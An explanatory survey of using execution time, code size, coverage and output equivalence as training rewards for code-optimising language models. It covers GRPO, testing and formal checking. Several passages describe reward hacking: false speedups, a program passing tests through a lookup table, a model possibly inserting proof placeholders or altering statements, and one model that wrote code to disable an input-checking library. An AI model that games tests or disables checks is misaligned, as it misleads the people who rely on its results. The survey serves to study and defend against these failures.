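# Execution time, code size, test coverage and output equivalence as rewards for AI code optimisation, and their limits

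## Scoring a code change automatically

Code optimisation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job with less running time, storage, memory or electricity. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, have done part of this work automatically for decades, and programmers have done much of the rest by hand. Large language models, which generate text, including code, now do some of the programmers' share. They produce rewrites quickly and in bulk, but many are wrong or no faster than the original. Even for compilers, *A Survey on Compiler Autotuning using Machine Learning* (Ashouri, Killian and colleagues, 2018) calls "optimisation" a misnomer, because the transformed code may perform worse than the original. Rewrites therefore have to be measured, and when there are thousands of them, the measurement has to be automatic.

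The idea of generating many versions of a program and keeping the one that measures best predates language models. Massalin's 1987 "superoptimiser" enumerated longer and longer instruction sequences until one matched the original program on a set of test cases (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012, *Stochastic Superoptimization*). In the mid-1990s, compiler researchers turned to machine learning to choose and order optimisations. *Genetic Improvement of Software* (Petke, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2018) surveys methods that search for better variants of existing software, mostly by simulated evolution. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model to generate those variants.

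### The loop, on one small function

Each round of training gives the model a task, such as "make this faster", and a reference program, the original code whose outputs define correct behaviour. The model writes a proposed replacement, called the candidate. A sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm, builds and runs the candidate. Other software compares its outputs with those of the reference program and takes measurements, and a formula turns the results into one number, the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with the next task.

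The reference program below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the candidate after it uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead.

```python
def total(n):                  # reference program
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s

def total(n):                  # candidate
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Suppose the test suite consists of four inputs: 1, 5, 10 and 100. With invented figures, the four signals might come out like this:

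| Signal | Reference program | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output equivalence, checked on four inputs | 1, 15, 55, 5050 | 1, 15, 55, 5050 | 4 of 4 agree |
| Execution time at n = 1,000 | 30 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds | speedup of 300 |
| Code size after compilation | 40 bytes | 20 bytes | half the size |
| Test coverage | 100% of lines | 100% of lines | no change |

Output equivalence means that the candidate and the reference give the same output on every allowed input, and four inputs can only check a sample of these. Speedup is the running time of the baseline, here the reference program, divided by the candidate's, so a value above 1 means the candidate is faster. The workload is the set of inputs on which the sandbox times a program, in this case the single value 1,000. Coverage is the share of lines or branches that the test suite executes, so unlike the other three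 measures, it describes the tests more than the program. It becomes a reward in its own right when the model's job is to write tests.

The candidate has a defect even though all four results look good. For any n below 1, the reference program's loop never starts, so the function returns 0, but for n = −2 the formula gives 1. If callers may pass negative numbers, the two programs are not equivalent, and none of the four tests can show this. Full coverage does not help, because the candidate's body has only one line and any test executes it.

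### How a score changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers rather than imitating correct ones. The answers are scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make higher-scoring answers more probable. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, an adjustment made on one function also changes the answers the model produces for the next.

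A raw score is hard to use alone. A reward of 2 may be excellent on one problem and poor on another. Older methods trained a second network to predict what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network: it samples several answers to the same problem and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each answer then receives an "advantage",

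$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Two brakes keep the change small: a cap on how much one update can gain by shifting an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model.

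This example uses a simple, made-up reward to score a group of four answers to the summing task. Each answer must pass a correctness gate, a pass/fail check that comes before speed counts. If any test output differs from the expected output, the reward is 0. Otherwise, it is the speedup, capped at 5.

| Answer | Passes the four tests | Speedup | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula `n * (n + 1) // 2` | yes | 300 | 5 | +1.60 |
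| Python's built-in `sum` over the same range | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The reference program, returned unchanged | yes | 1 | 1 | −0.53 |
| A wrong formula, `n * n // 2` | no | not counted | 0 | −1.07 |

The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so training pushes the model towards the formula and away from the bottom two answers. It neither encourages nor discourages the built-in `sum`, whose reward equals the average, even though `sum` is twice as fast as the original and correct for every n. Adding −2 to the test inputs makes the formula fail the gate. The rewards then become 0, 2, 1 and 0, the average drops to 0.75, and training favours `sum` most.

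The basic form of GRPO also gives every token (word fragment) of an answer the same advantage, so a useless line in a fast program is reinforced as much as the line that made it fast. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Larger groups make such ties less common. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied the method to a much larger model, sampled 16.

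Dividing by the standard deviation can give a tiny difference in speed as much weight as a large one. If three answers in a group of four earn exactly 1 and the fourth earns more for being faster, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 whether it is 1% or 400% faster. For pass/fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division weights a small improvement by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. That weight is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already identified this as a bias by difficulty, and the Dr. GRPO variant leaves the division out. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also leave it out in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, where they reward models for fast solutions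 to competitive-programming problems, because they did not want a random timing fluctuation to weigh as much as a real discovery.

### In what sense the signals are ground truth

People who train models this way often call such rewards "ground truth" to distinguish them from the scores of a learned judge. In much language-model training, the reward comes from a second model, fitted to human preferences, that predicts how well people would like an answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this with training on a program's result, such as that of a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of behaviour. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the usual name for training on program-checked answers, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

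Early reports were optimistic about automatic scoring. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks, including test cases for programming problems, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing that they could be exploited in large-scale training.

A candidate's execution time of 0.1 microseconds on a given machine with a given input is a fact about that run and does not depend on anyone's taste. Alshahwan and colleagues use "ground truth" in this sense for the execution time that a test environment returns. But the measurement is evidence only of how long that run took. Concluding that the code is better also requires assuming that the tested inputs resemble those the program will receive, and that running time is what its owner cares about.

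A reward that includes execution time or code size can be wrong even when the program is correct. For example, a correct program can earn a speed bonus because another job was slowing the machine while the baseline ran. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives only one remaining way for a verifiable reward to fail, which is that an answer passes the checks without being correct. That is nearly right for a pure pass/fail reward, but it omits timing errors like this one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a better account, noting that programmatic checks are objective but narrow, and that many different behaviours end up with the same score. Under the four tests above, the formula that breaks on negative numbers and a repaired version both earn 5.

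### Proxies and reward hacking

Every reward in the loop is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people want. Training optimises the proxy directly, so the reward can rise without the improvement it was supposed to measure. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention on the model's part. In the example, training favoured the formula because it scored well, and the update used only the score.

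*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy and a true reward as "hackable" if there are two ways of behaving such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Its example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms of equal value. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 even though it leaves more of the house clean. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal can occur, so an incomplete proxy is not necessarily hackable.

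Their general result, however, is that if the robot, or a language model, may follow any random mixture of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it never varies or ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does. Any other proxy ranks some pair of behaviours the wrong way round, though training may never come near that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, in which reward hacking has happened when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the initial policy, or model. By that definition, a model that learns to produce code that scores as faster with no real gain has not hacked the reward. The broader sense, in which the reward has gone up for the wrong reason, is more useful for code, because a false speedup misleads whoever relies on it even when the program still works.

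The problem is worse on harder tasks. *Kevin* (2025) observes that in training on GPU code, when a model cannot yet solve a task, a false success may be the only answer in the group with any reward. GRPO gives a single success among sixteen pass/fail answers an advantage of about 3.9, whether or not the success is genuine.

### Three gaps between a score and better code

A high score can mislead for reasons that call for quite different repairs, and it saves confusion to keep them apart.

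Timing measurements can be wrong. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023) checked for this by timing identical programs against each other. The true speedup in such a test is 1, but according to Chambon and colleagues, the measurements showed a spurious speedup of 1.91. Possible remedies are quieter machines, repeated runs, or a simulated processor that gives the same time on every run, which the 2023 paper used.

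Alternatively, the measurement may be accurate but the sample of inputs too narrow. The missing −2 is an example of this in checking correctness, and the same can happen with speed. If the reference program takes 0.4 microseconds at n = 10, the candidate's speedup there is 4, and the figures of 4 and 300 are each correct for their own workload. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this an error of scope and gives the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The highway readings can all be correct and still miss that congestion.

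The remaining possibility is that the reward measures something nobody wanted. If `total` runs only once, at the start of a program that runs for an hour, the 300-fold speedup is real but saves only 30 microseconds. If the task is to write better tests and the reward is coverage, a suite can score 100% by executing every line without checking any output, and it will detect almost no faults. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* also describes a milder, related problem called misweighting, where the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a small gain in speed outweighs a large increase in code size.

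*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts exploits in coding tasks into 54 kinds. Its broad categories include degraded solution quality as well as exploitation of the tests, so a stronger test suite is not enough. More accurate timing would not be enough either, because timing the function at n = 1,000 would never reveal the fault at −2. Even a proof of equivalence for every integer would not show that nobody needed this function to run faster.

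## Checking that the new program gives the same outputs

Speed and size count for nothing if the new program gives wrong answers. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, call two programs $p$ and $q$ equivalent on a set $I$ of allowed inputs when

$$\forall s \in I:\ [\![p]\!](s) = [\![q]\!](s),$$

where $[\![p]\!](s)$ stands for the output of $p$ on input $s$ and has no value if $p$ runs forever. Equivalent programs therefore finish on the same inputs and agree whenever they finish. The choice of $I$ can settle the matter by itself, as it did for the summing formula, which goes wrong only on negative numbers.

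The meaning of "output" varies too. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,400 program pairs for testing language models, uses four definitions. For GPU programs, it ignores rounding errors. For machine code, it compares only the registers (a processor's small storage slots) that hold the result. For competition programs, it requires the same output on every input that the problem statement allows. For C programs from which a compiler had removed unused statements, it applies a stricter rule that both versions must hold the same values at every corresponding point during the run.

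No general procedure can decide equivalence. The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program P and input x, whether P ever stops on x. Consider two functions:

```python
def a(n):
    return 0

def b(n):
    return 1 if stops_within(P, x, n) else 0
```

The helper `stops_within` simulates the first n steps of P on x, so `b` always finishes. If P never stops, `b` returns 0 for every n, and the two functions are equivalent. If P stops after five million steps, they differ for every n from 5,000,000 upwards. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every such pair could also decide whether any program P stops on x, which Turing proved impossible.

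Many pairs of programs are still easy to check. The theorem means only that any correct checker must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. A single input on which the outputs differ disproves equivalence, but testing can prove equivalence only by covering every allowed input. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests per second.

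### Running both programs on chosen inputs

The usual substitute is differential testing, in which a test harness runs the reference and the candidate on the same inputs and compares the results. The reference's outputs serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand. The inputs can come from an existing test suite, a random generator or a language model.

Suppose the harness draws its inputs independently at random, and the candidate's output is wrong on a share $p$ of the draws. One test misses the fault with probability $1-p$, and $n$ tests all miss it with probability

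$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 100 tests miss it about 90% of the time, 1,000 tests about 37% and 3,000 tests about 5%. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about $3/p$ tests, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs affected. Passing 100 tests therefore gives 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3%. Training produces candidates in bulk, and of 10,000 with a one-in-a-thousand fault, about 9,050 would pass 100 tests and be rewarded for speed.

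The calculation assumes that the candidate program and the tests were chosen independently. Training a model for many rounds against the same fixed inputs breaks this assumption, because training reinforces whatever passes on those inputs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) describes the extreme case, a program that passes every test by looking up the inputs in a table of stored answers but fails at the actual task.

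The value of $p$ also depends on where the inputs come from. The following functions find the midpoint between two positions in a list, as a binary search does, using Java's 32-bit integers:

```java
int midpoint(int lo, int hi) {      // reference
    return lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
}

int midpoint(int lo, int hi) {      // candidate
    return (lo + hi) / 2;
}
```

The candidate does one fewer subtraction than the reference. For 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the two functions return the same result unless lo + hi exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value a 32-bit signed integer can hold. Above that, the sum wraps round to a negative number. For lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the reference returns 1,750,000,000 and the candidate returns −397,483,648.

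If the test inputs are positions in lists of up to a million items, the sum never gets near the limit. Then $p = 0$, and the chance of a miss is $(1-0)^n = 1$ however many tests are run. If the harness draws both numbers from the whole non-negative range, about half the pairs overflow, and the chance that ten tests all miss the fault is less than one in a thousand. More tests help only if some of them can trigger the fault. As with the summing formula, full coverage would not reveal the problem (see "Measuring test coverage").

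*VecTrans* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that follows the same pattern. A language model rewrote loops so that a compiler could vectorise them, which means processing several array elements with one instruction. One loop, s481, updates the elements of an array `a` in order and stops at the first position where another array, `d`, contains a negative number. The model's version searches all of `d` first and makes no updates if it finds a negative number. With `d` = [2, −1], the original updates the first element of `a` and the rewrite does not. The tests never triggered this difference because their inputs, also written by a language model, were mostly positive. GPU kernels have also passed tests that used a narrow range of inputs (discussed in "GPU kernels as a test of speed rewards").

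Good test inputs therefore include zero, negative numbers, empty lists, duplicates and the largest values a type can hold, as well as typical data. The tests themselves should also be checked. The VecTrans harness first runs them on two copies of the original function, whose outputs must match. It then inverts every bit of one copy's return value and checks that the tests fail. This catches a test suite that doesn't compare outputs, but gives little evidence that the tests would catch rare faults, because a function that is wrong on every input is the easiest kind to detect.

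### What counts as the same output

Exact comparison works for integers and text. It is too strict for floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers use for most scientific work, because the order of operations changes the rounding. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Many legitimate optimisations reorder sums in this way, so harnesses accept small differences. Python's standard test for closeness, with which Allamanis and Yin compare results, accepts $a$ and $b$ when

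$$|a-b| \le \max(r \cdot \max(|a|,|b|),\ t),$$

where $r$ is a relative tolerance, by default one part in a billion, and $t$ is an absolute tolerance, by default zero.

The tolerance $t$ has to fit the size of the outputs and the amount of rounding error the calculation can accumulate. With $t = 0$, a result of 0 never matches one of 10⁻¹⁵, even though the difference may be only rounding error. If $t$ is 0.01 and the correct results are all around 0.001, a candidate that returns zero every time passes.

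Small differences can also accumulate when a system improves a program over many rounds. If it compares each version only with the previous one, a 1% tolerance allows an output to double in 70 rounds. Comparing every version with the original program prevents this.

An exact comparison can also reject a correct answer because of its order. A task may require the positions of certain items without specifying an order, so [3, 4] and [4, 3] are both right. Converting both answers to sets fixes that example but treats [3, 3, 4] and [3, 4, 4] as equal. Sorting both lists before comparing them avoids the error. When a task has several different correct answers, such as two equally short routes, the harness has to check that the candidate's answer is valid instead of matching it to the reference's.

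When a program uses random numbers, the harness can give the original and the candidate the same seed, the starting value of the random number generator. This fails if the candidate draws its numbers in a different order, and the harness then has to compare distributions over many runs. In 6,000 throws of a simulated die, each face should come up about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 29. A check that allows three standard deviations either way would nearly always accept a die that shows a six 17% of the time instead of 16.7%.

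### What matching outputs leaves out

Comparing return values ignores everything else a program does. In Python, `sorted(xs)[0]` and a function that calls `xs.sort()` and then returns `xs[0]` both give the smallest element of a list, but the second also reorders the caller's list. Allamanis and Yin warn that side effects like this can go unnoticed without careful isolation and checking. Comparing return values also misses increases in memory use, such as when a candidate gains speed by storing an enormous table of precomputed results.

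Checking outputs also requires a rule for comparing errors. Allamanis and Yin treat all Python exceptions as equal, whatever their type or message. That is reasonable for judging answers to programming exercises, but in a larger system it can hide a real change, because the surrounding code may handle one type of exception and crash on another. Programs that never finish are also hard to compare, because a harness can only set a time limit, which doesn't distinguish a very slow program from an endless one.

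In security code, running time is part of the behaviour. A careful password check compares every character even after finding a mismatch, so that the time taken doesn't reveal how much of a guess was right. A version that returns at the first mismatch is faster and gives the same answer on every input, so a reward for speed favours it even though its running time leaks this information.

Matching the reference also preserves its bugs. If the original had used the overflowing midpoint formula and the rewrite the safe one, the harness would mark the rewrite as faulty on exactly the inputs where it fixes the overflow. Somebody has to correct the reference's errors, or exclude the inputs they affect, before its outputs can serve as the standard.

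### Programs that passed weak tests

Researchers on automatic program repair ran into the limits of tests well before researchers on language models did. GenProg, a system from the late 2000s, evolved patches for a faulty C program until the patched program passed its tests. In 2012 its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found that only 2 of the 55 bugs had a correct patch.

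Part of the problem was that some test scripts checked only whether the program had exited normally, not what it output. When outputs were compared properly, GenProg had patches that passed the tests for just 18 of the 55 bugs. Most of the reported patches were equivalent to deleting functionality. To demonstrate this, the four researchers built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. Comparing outputs fixes the flaw in the test scripts, but catching patches that delete functionality also requires tests for the deleted features.

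Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks for code from language models. A language model writes some initial inputs, a program alters them in many ways, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The enlarged version of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, had 80 times as many tests as the original. Pass rates fell by up to 28.9% across the 26 models they evaluated. They also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

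In Allamanis and Yin's method, ProbeGen, a language model reads the reference program and each candidate, then writes inputs on which the two might differ. The harness runs both programs on these inputs and shows the model the outputs, which the model uses to write more inputs. The search branches, starting with three attempts and running for up to four rounds, so it needs at most 21 model calls per candidate. Because the harness executes every proposed input, a mistaken guess by the model only wastes a call.

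Two functions can differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task. ProbeGen found functions that gave different outputs for a negative number of students, and others that gave different counts for text containing certain Greek capitals. It therefore uses a second prompt to ask a model whether each difference matters.

Allamanis and Yin tried the method on about 10,000 solutions to Python problems in the LBPP benchmark. ProbeGen reported a significant difference from the reference in 24.3% of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's own tests. Without the filter, the figure would have been 43.1%. Human reviewers judged 77.1% of a sample of the reported differences to be valid, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. This rate of hidden faults is high, but the prompts were designed to produce varied and sometimes wrong code, so ordinary output may well have fewer faults.

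ProbeGen also missed some faults. In 5.9% of all the solutions that both methods could run, it found no difference although the ordinary tests failed. Allamanis and Yin sensibly recommend running the ordinary tests first, which take less compute, and using ProbeGen only on solutions that pass. The model that searches for inputs needs supervision too. In one run it wrote code to disable the library that checked its inputs' types, though the attempt failed.

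### Asking a model for the verdict

A simpler method is to ask a language model whether the two programs are equivalent. Li and colleagues tested 17 models this way in early 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but on only 59.0% of pairs of GPU programs. The models tended to classify programs as not equivalent when their structures differed greatly, and good optimisations often change a program's structure.

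Overall accuracy can hide a model's tendency to favour one answer, so equivalent and non-equivalent pairs need separate figures, which two later studies give. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested nine models on human-written competition programs. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built the CETBench benchmark from similar programs and also made small edits to them. The table gives results for unedited pairs in which both programs are in the same language.

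| Model and study | Right on equivalent pairs | Right on non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sun and colleagues | 80–84% | 83–93% |
| Mistral-7B, Sun and colleagues | 100% | 2–3% |
| GPT-5.1, Oza and colleagues | 50–57% | 85% |

Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged nearly every pair of programs equivalent. GPT-5.1 recognised identical programs every time but accepted only about half of the equivalent pairs in which two people had solved the same problem differently. When Oza and colleagues took two identical programs and made an edit that changed the meaning, such as reversing a condition, GPT-5.1 detected the change in 93% of cases. Harmless edits to identical programs lowered its accuracy from 100% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also found that o4-mini's answers changed substantially between runs with the same settings.

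GPT-5.1's low score may also be due to how the pairs were labelled. Both studies label two programs equivalent if both pass the contest's tests, and ProbeGen's results suggest how often such programs differ on other inputs. CETBench also leaves out of the prompt the problem description, which specifies the allowed inputs. Some of GPT-5.1's answers that were marked wrong may therefore have been right about inputs that the tests did not include. Each non-equivalent pair contains a program that failed the contest's tests, so these pairs cannot show how well a model would detect the subtler faults that tests miss.

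The newest models judge equivalence more accurately, but the evidence comes only from pairs of programs that were equivalent. Wang and colleagues tested five models in late 2026 on 200 such pairs, all short programs, and 90.6% of the verdicts were right. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on all 200, but a program that always printed "equivalent" would have got the same score.

The researchers also looked closely at one pair, a routine for drawing the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal, and an optimised version of it. The original resets two variables after each pixel, while the optimised version resets them just before the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the two equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that these variables always have the same values in both programs at the start of the outer loop. In a run that the researchers reconstructed, the values at that point were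 (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version. A reader had to rebuild the proof to find this error.

### Checks that cover every input

When the set of allowed inputs is small, the harness can try them all. A function of one 16-bit integer has 65,536 possible inputs. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion, which would take about 72 minutes to test at a million tests per second. For functions without side effects or randomness, testing every input shows whether the two programs' outputs are equivalent as conclusively as a proof would.

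A program's structure can reduce the number of tests needed to cover all its inputs. A sorting routine that only compares its inputs and moves them around behaves the same way whenever the inputs have the same relative order. Five numbers have only 541 possible relative orders, counting ties, so 541 tests cover every possible input. AlphaDev, covered in "Measuring code size", targeted short sorting routines of this kind. This reasoning fails if the routine does arithmetic on the numbers or treats a particular value specially.

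For larger domains, a solver can reason about all inputs at once. The best-known tool of this type for compilers is Alive2, which works on the intermediate representation (IR) of LLVM, a widely used family of compiler components. Checking one particular rewrite like this, instead of proving the whole compiler correct, is called translation validation. It has four steps:

1. Compile both versions of the function to IR.
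2. Translate each version into a logical formula in which the inputs are unknowns.
3. Ask the solver for any input on which the new version breaks the rules.
4. Report the input if the solver finds one, or report success if it shows that none exists. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

For the midpoint functions, limited to 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the solver would find an overflowing pair without anybody having thought of overflow.

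The rule in step 3 is slightly looser than equivalence. Languages such as C leave the result of some operations undefined, including division by zero and overflow of signed integers, and compilers use that freedom. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation that Alive2 checks, called refinement. The new version must return the same value as the original wherever that value is well defined, but may do anything where the original divides by zero. A milder case, such as a forbidden overflow, produces a marker called "poison" instead of a value. The new version may then return poison or any value, but must not do something like divide by zero.

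Refinement works in only one direction, so in C the safe midpoint formula can replace the one that overflows, but not the other way round. A refinement check therefore allows a rewrite to fix some bugs that an exact comparison would require it to keep.

VecTrans uses Alive2 to check loops rewritten by a language model. After each rewrite, it runs tests and then uses Alive2 to compare the IR of the two versions before the compiler vectorises anything. If any stage fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. VecTrans succeeded on 24 of 51 functions that the compilers could not vectorise, and those 24 ran 1.77 times as fast on average (geometric mean). Calls to the model cost about $0.012 per function. The success rate fell from 46% to 25% without the tests and to 33% without Alive2.

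The faulty version of s481 passed both the tests and Alive2. Alive2 unrolls a loop by writing out its body a fixed number of times, and it does not check any further iterations. For a program with loops, a pass therefore covers only short runs. Only one of the 25 rewrites was wrong, but a model in training would have received full reward for it.

Multiplication and division are also hard to check, because the solver turns each operation into a circuit of individual bits, and the circuits for these two grow large. Liao and colleagues tested (x / y) · y ≤ x, which holds for all positive whole numbers when division rounds down. Alive2 had not confirmed it for 32-bit integers after two hours. Alive2 also checks only one integer width at a time, so a result for 32 bits doesn't establish the same result for 64 bits.

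### Proofs that software can check

A person or a current language model can prove that inequality in a few lines of algebra. A proof assistant such as Lean can then check each step mechanically, so nobody has to trust the model. Trivet, the system of Liao and colleagues, combines a language model with Lean. Ordinary software first writes the statement to be proved, handles the routine cases and leaves gaps for the harder parts. GPT-5.5 fills the gaps, and Lean checks the result and returns any errors. Meanwhile, the model searches for a counterexample in case the rewrite is wrong.

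Lean lets a placeholder stand in for a missing proof, and a model could also change the statement to make it easier to prove. Trivet accepts a proof only if it contains no placeholders, uses only the standard axioms and leaves the statement and both programs unchanged.

Liao and colleagues tested the system on 148 rewrites from LLVM's development records, half of which were valid. "Any width" in the table means a single result must hold for integers of every permitted size.

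| Rewrites | Alive2 | Trivet |
|---|---|---|
| 15 valid, fixed width, easy for Alive2 | 15 proved, each in under 1 s | 15 proved, median 463 s |
| 15 valid, fixed width, hard for Alive2 | 5 proved within two hours | 15 proved, median 492 s |
| 30 valid, any width | outside its scope | 30 proved, median 614 s |
| 30 invalid, fixed width | 29 refuted, median 0.1 s | 30 refuted, median 46 s |
| 30 invalid, any width | outside its scope | 30 refuted, median 56 s |
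| 28 with a loop | short runs only | 27 settled |

Alive2 does worse on valid rewrites here than it would in daily use, because the hard cases are ones it could not finish within its usual ten-second limit. On easy cases it is hundreds of times faster than Trivet, which suggests trying Alive2 first and using Trivet only for the cases Alive2 does not resolve.

For loops, a proof can do something that unrolling cannot. One of the rewrites concerns a function that divides n by a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new version computes n / (a · b) directly, rounding down. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. If x is what remains and q is the count so far, the invariant is

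$$q + \lfloor x/b \rfloor = \lfloor n/(ab) \rfloor.$$

With n = 47, a = 2 and b = 5, the loop starts at x = 23 and q = 0, so the sum q + ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 + 4 = 4. After one subtraction, x is 18 and q is 1, and the sum is 1 + 3 = 4. Each pass raises the first term by one and lowers the second by one, so the sum never changes. When x drops below b, the second term is zero, so q must equal the answer. This argument holds for any number of passes. In Trivet, the model supplies the invariant, and finding it is the creative step.

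Trivet accepts only one simple form of loop, and only if the rewrite removes the loop. It supports integer operations but not memory access or floating-point arithmetic, which excludes GPU kernels and most of what an ordinary application does.

Wang and colleagues gave models more freedom by letting them choose how to split the two programs into matching pieces and what to claim about each pair. For example, a model might claim that if y is twice x beforehand, it is still twice x after one program adds 1 to x and the other adds 2 to y. These claims make up the proof, and a checker tests whether each step follows the rules and whether the claims fit together. The model may also leave a claim as an assumption, which the solver cvc5 must confirm.

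The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs on the first attempt, although the same models gave correct verdicts on 90.6% of the same pairs. When the models were told what had failed and tried again, acceptance rose to 79.7%. Opus 5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%, partly because 58 of its 200 first answers had been malformed. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94% without any feedback. When the models judged single claims from their own proofs, they accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted, so the solver was still needed.

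The checker may accept a proof that itself proves little. In the first proofs it accepted from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, assumptions covered 94% of the programs' statements, and the solver did nearly all the verification. The solver mostly used 16-bit integers and unrolled loops between 10 and 80 times, so its checks have the same kind of limit as Alive2's. The researchers had also kept only pairs that the solver could already confirm, so the results do not show that models can prove equivalence where the solver cannot.

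The programs were short, with 25 to 86 statements in each pair, and were written in small languages invented for the study. The whole experiment cost about $3,900 for five models. The cost per program pair, including the tasks that involved no proof, ranged from about 10 cents for Luna to $9 for GLM-5.3.

Such checks are practical for a rewrite that somebody intends to keep, but they are too slow to suit a training loop well. Trivet's proofs for valid rewrites without loops took 684 seconds on average. At that rate, checking a GRPO group of sixteen correct answers one after another would take about three hours, whereas a few thousand tests of a small function finish in well under a second.

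## Measuring execution time

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but its running time almost always varies. Two runs may differ by a fraction of a per cent on an otherwise idle machine or by a factor of two on a busy one. Once a candidate has passed the correctness checks, the harness has to distinguish this variation from real improvements.

### One timing run

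Suppose a harness runs a reference program and a candidate seven times each on the same input. The figures are invented and in milliseconds.

| | First run | Next six runs | Mean of the six | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 14.2 | 10.3, 10.1, 10.0, 10.2, 13.0, 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.15 | 10.0 |
| Candidate | 12.9 | 9.2, 9.0, 9.1, 9.3, 9.1, 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Speedup | 1.10 | | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

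The first run is slow because the processor has to fetch the program and its data from disk or main memory. Copies stay in the caches, small fast memories close to the processor, so later runs are faster. In languages such as Java, the system also compiles heavily used code while the program runs. Harnesses therefore usually discard one or more warm-up runs. This suits a function inside a server that runs for weeks, but for a command-line tool that starts afresh each time, the slow first run may be the one users wait for.

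Another process probably interrupted the reference's sixth run, which took 13.0 ms. The interruption increases the reference's mean time, which raises the candidate's speedup to 1.16 when it is calculated from means. The median and the minimum barely change. The minimum works well when interference can only add time, but it hides delays caused by the program itself, such as occasional pauses to reclaim unused memory. The median is a reasonable default.

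Very short functions are hard to time accurately from a single call. The summing formula needs only 0.1 microseconds, and reading the clock can itself take tens of nanoseconds, so a harness times perhaps 100,000 calls together and divides the total by the number of calls. The harness also has to use the results, because a compiler may delete calls whose results are never used.

Some programs hand work to another thread, a disk or a graphics processor and carry on immediately. If the harness stops the clock when the main program returns, it measures only how long the program took to submit the work. Before stopping the clock, the harness has to synchronise, which means waiting until all the work has finished. This matters most for GPU kernels, which have their own section.

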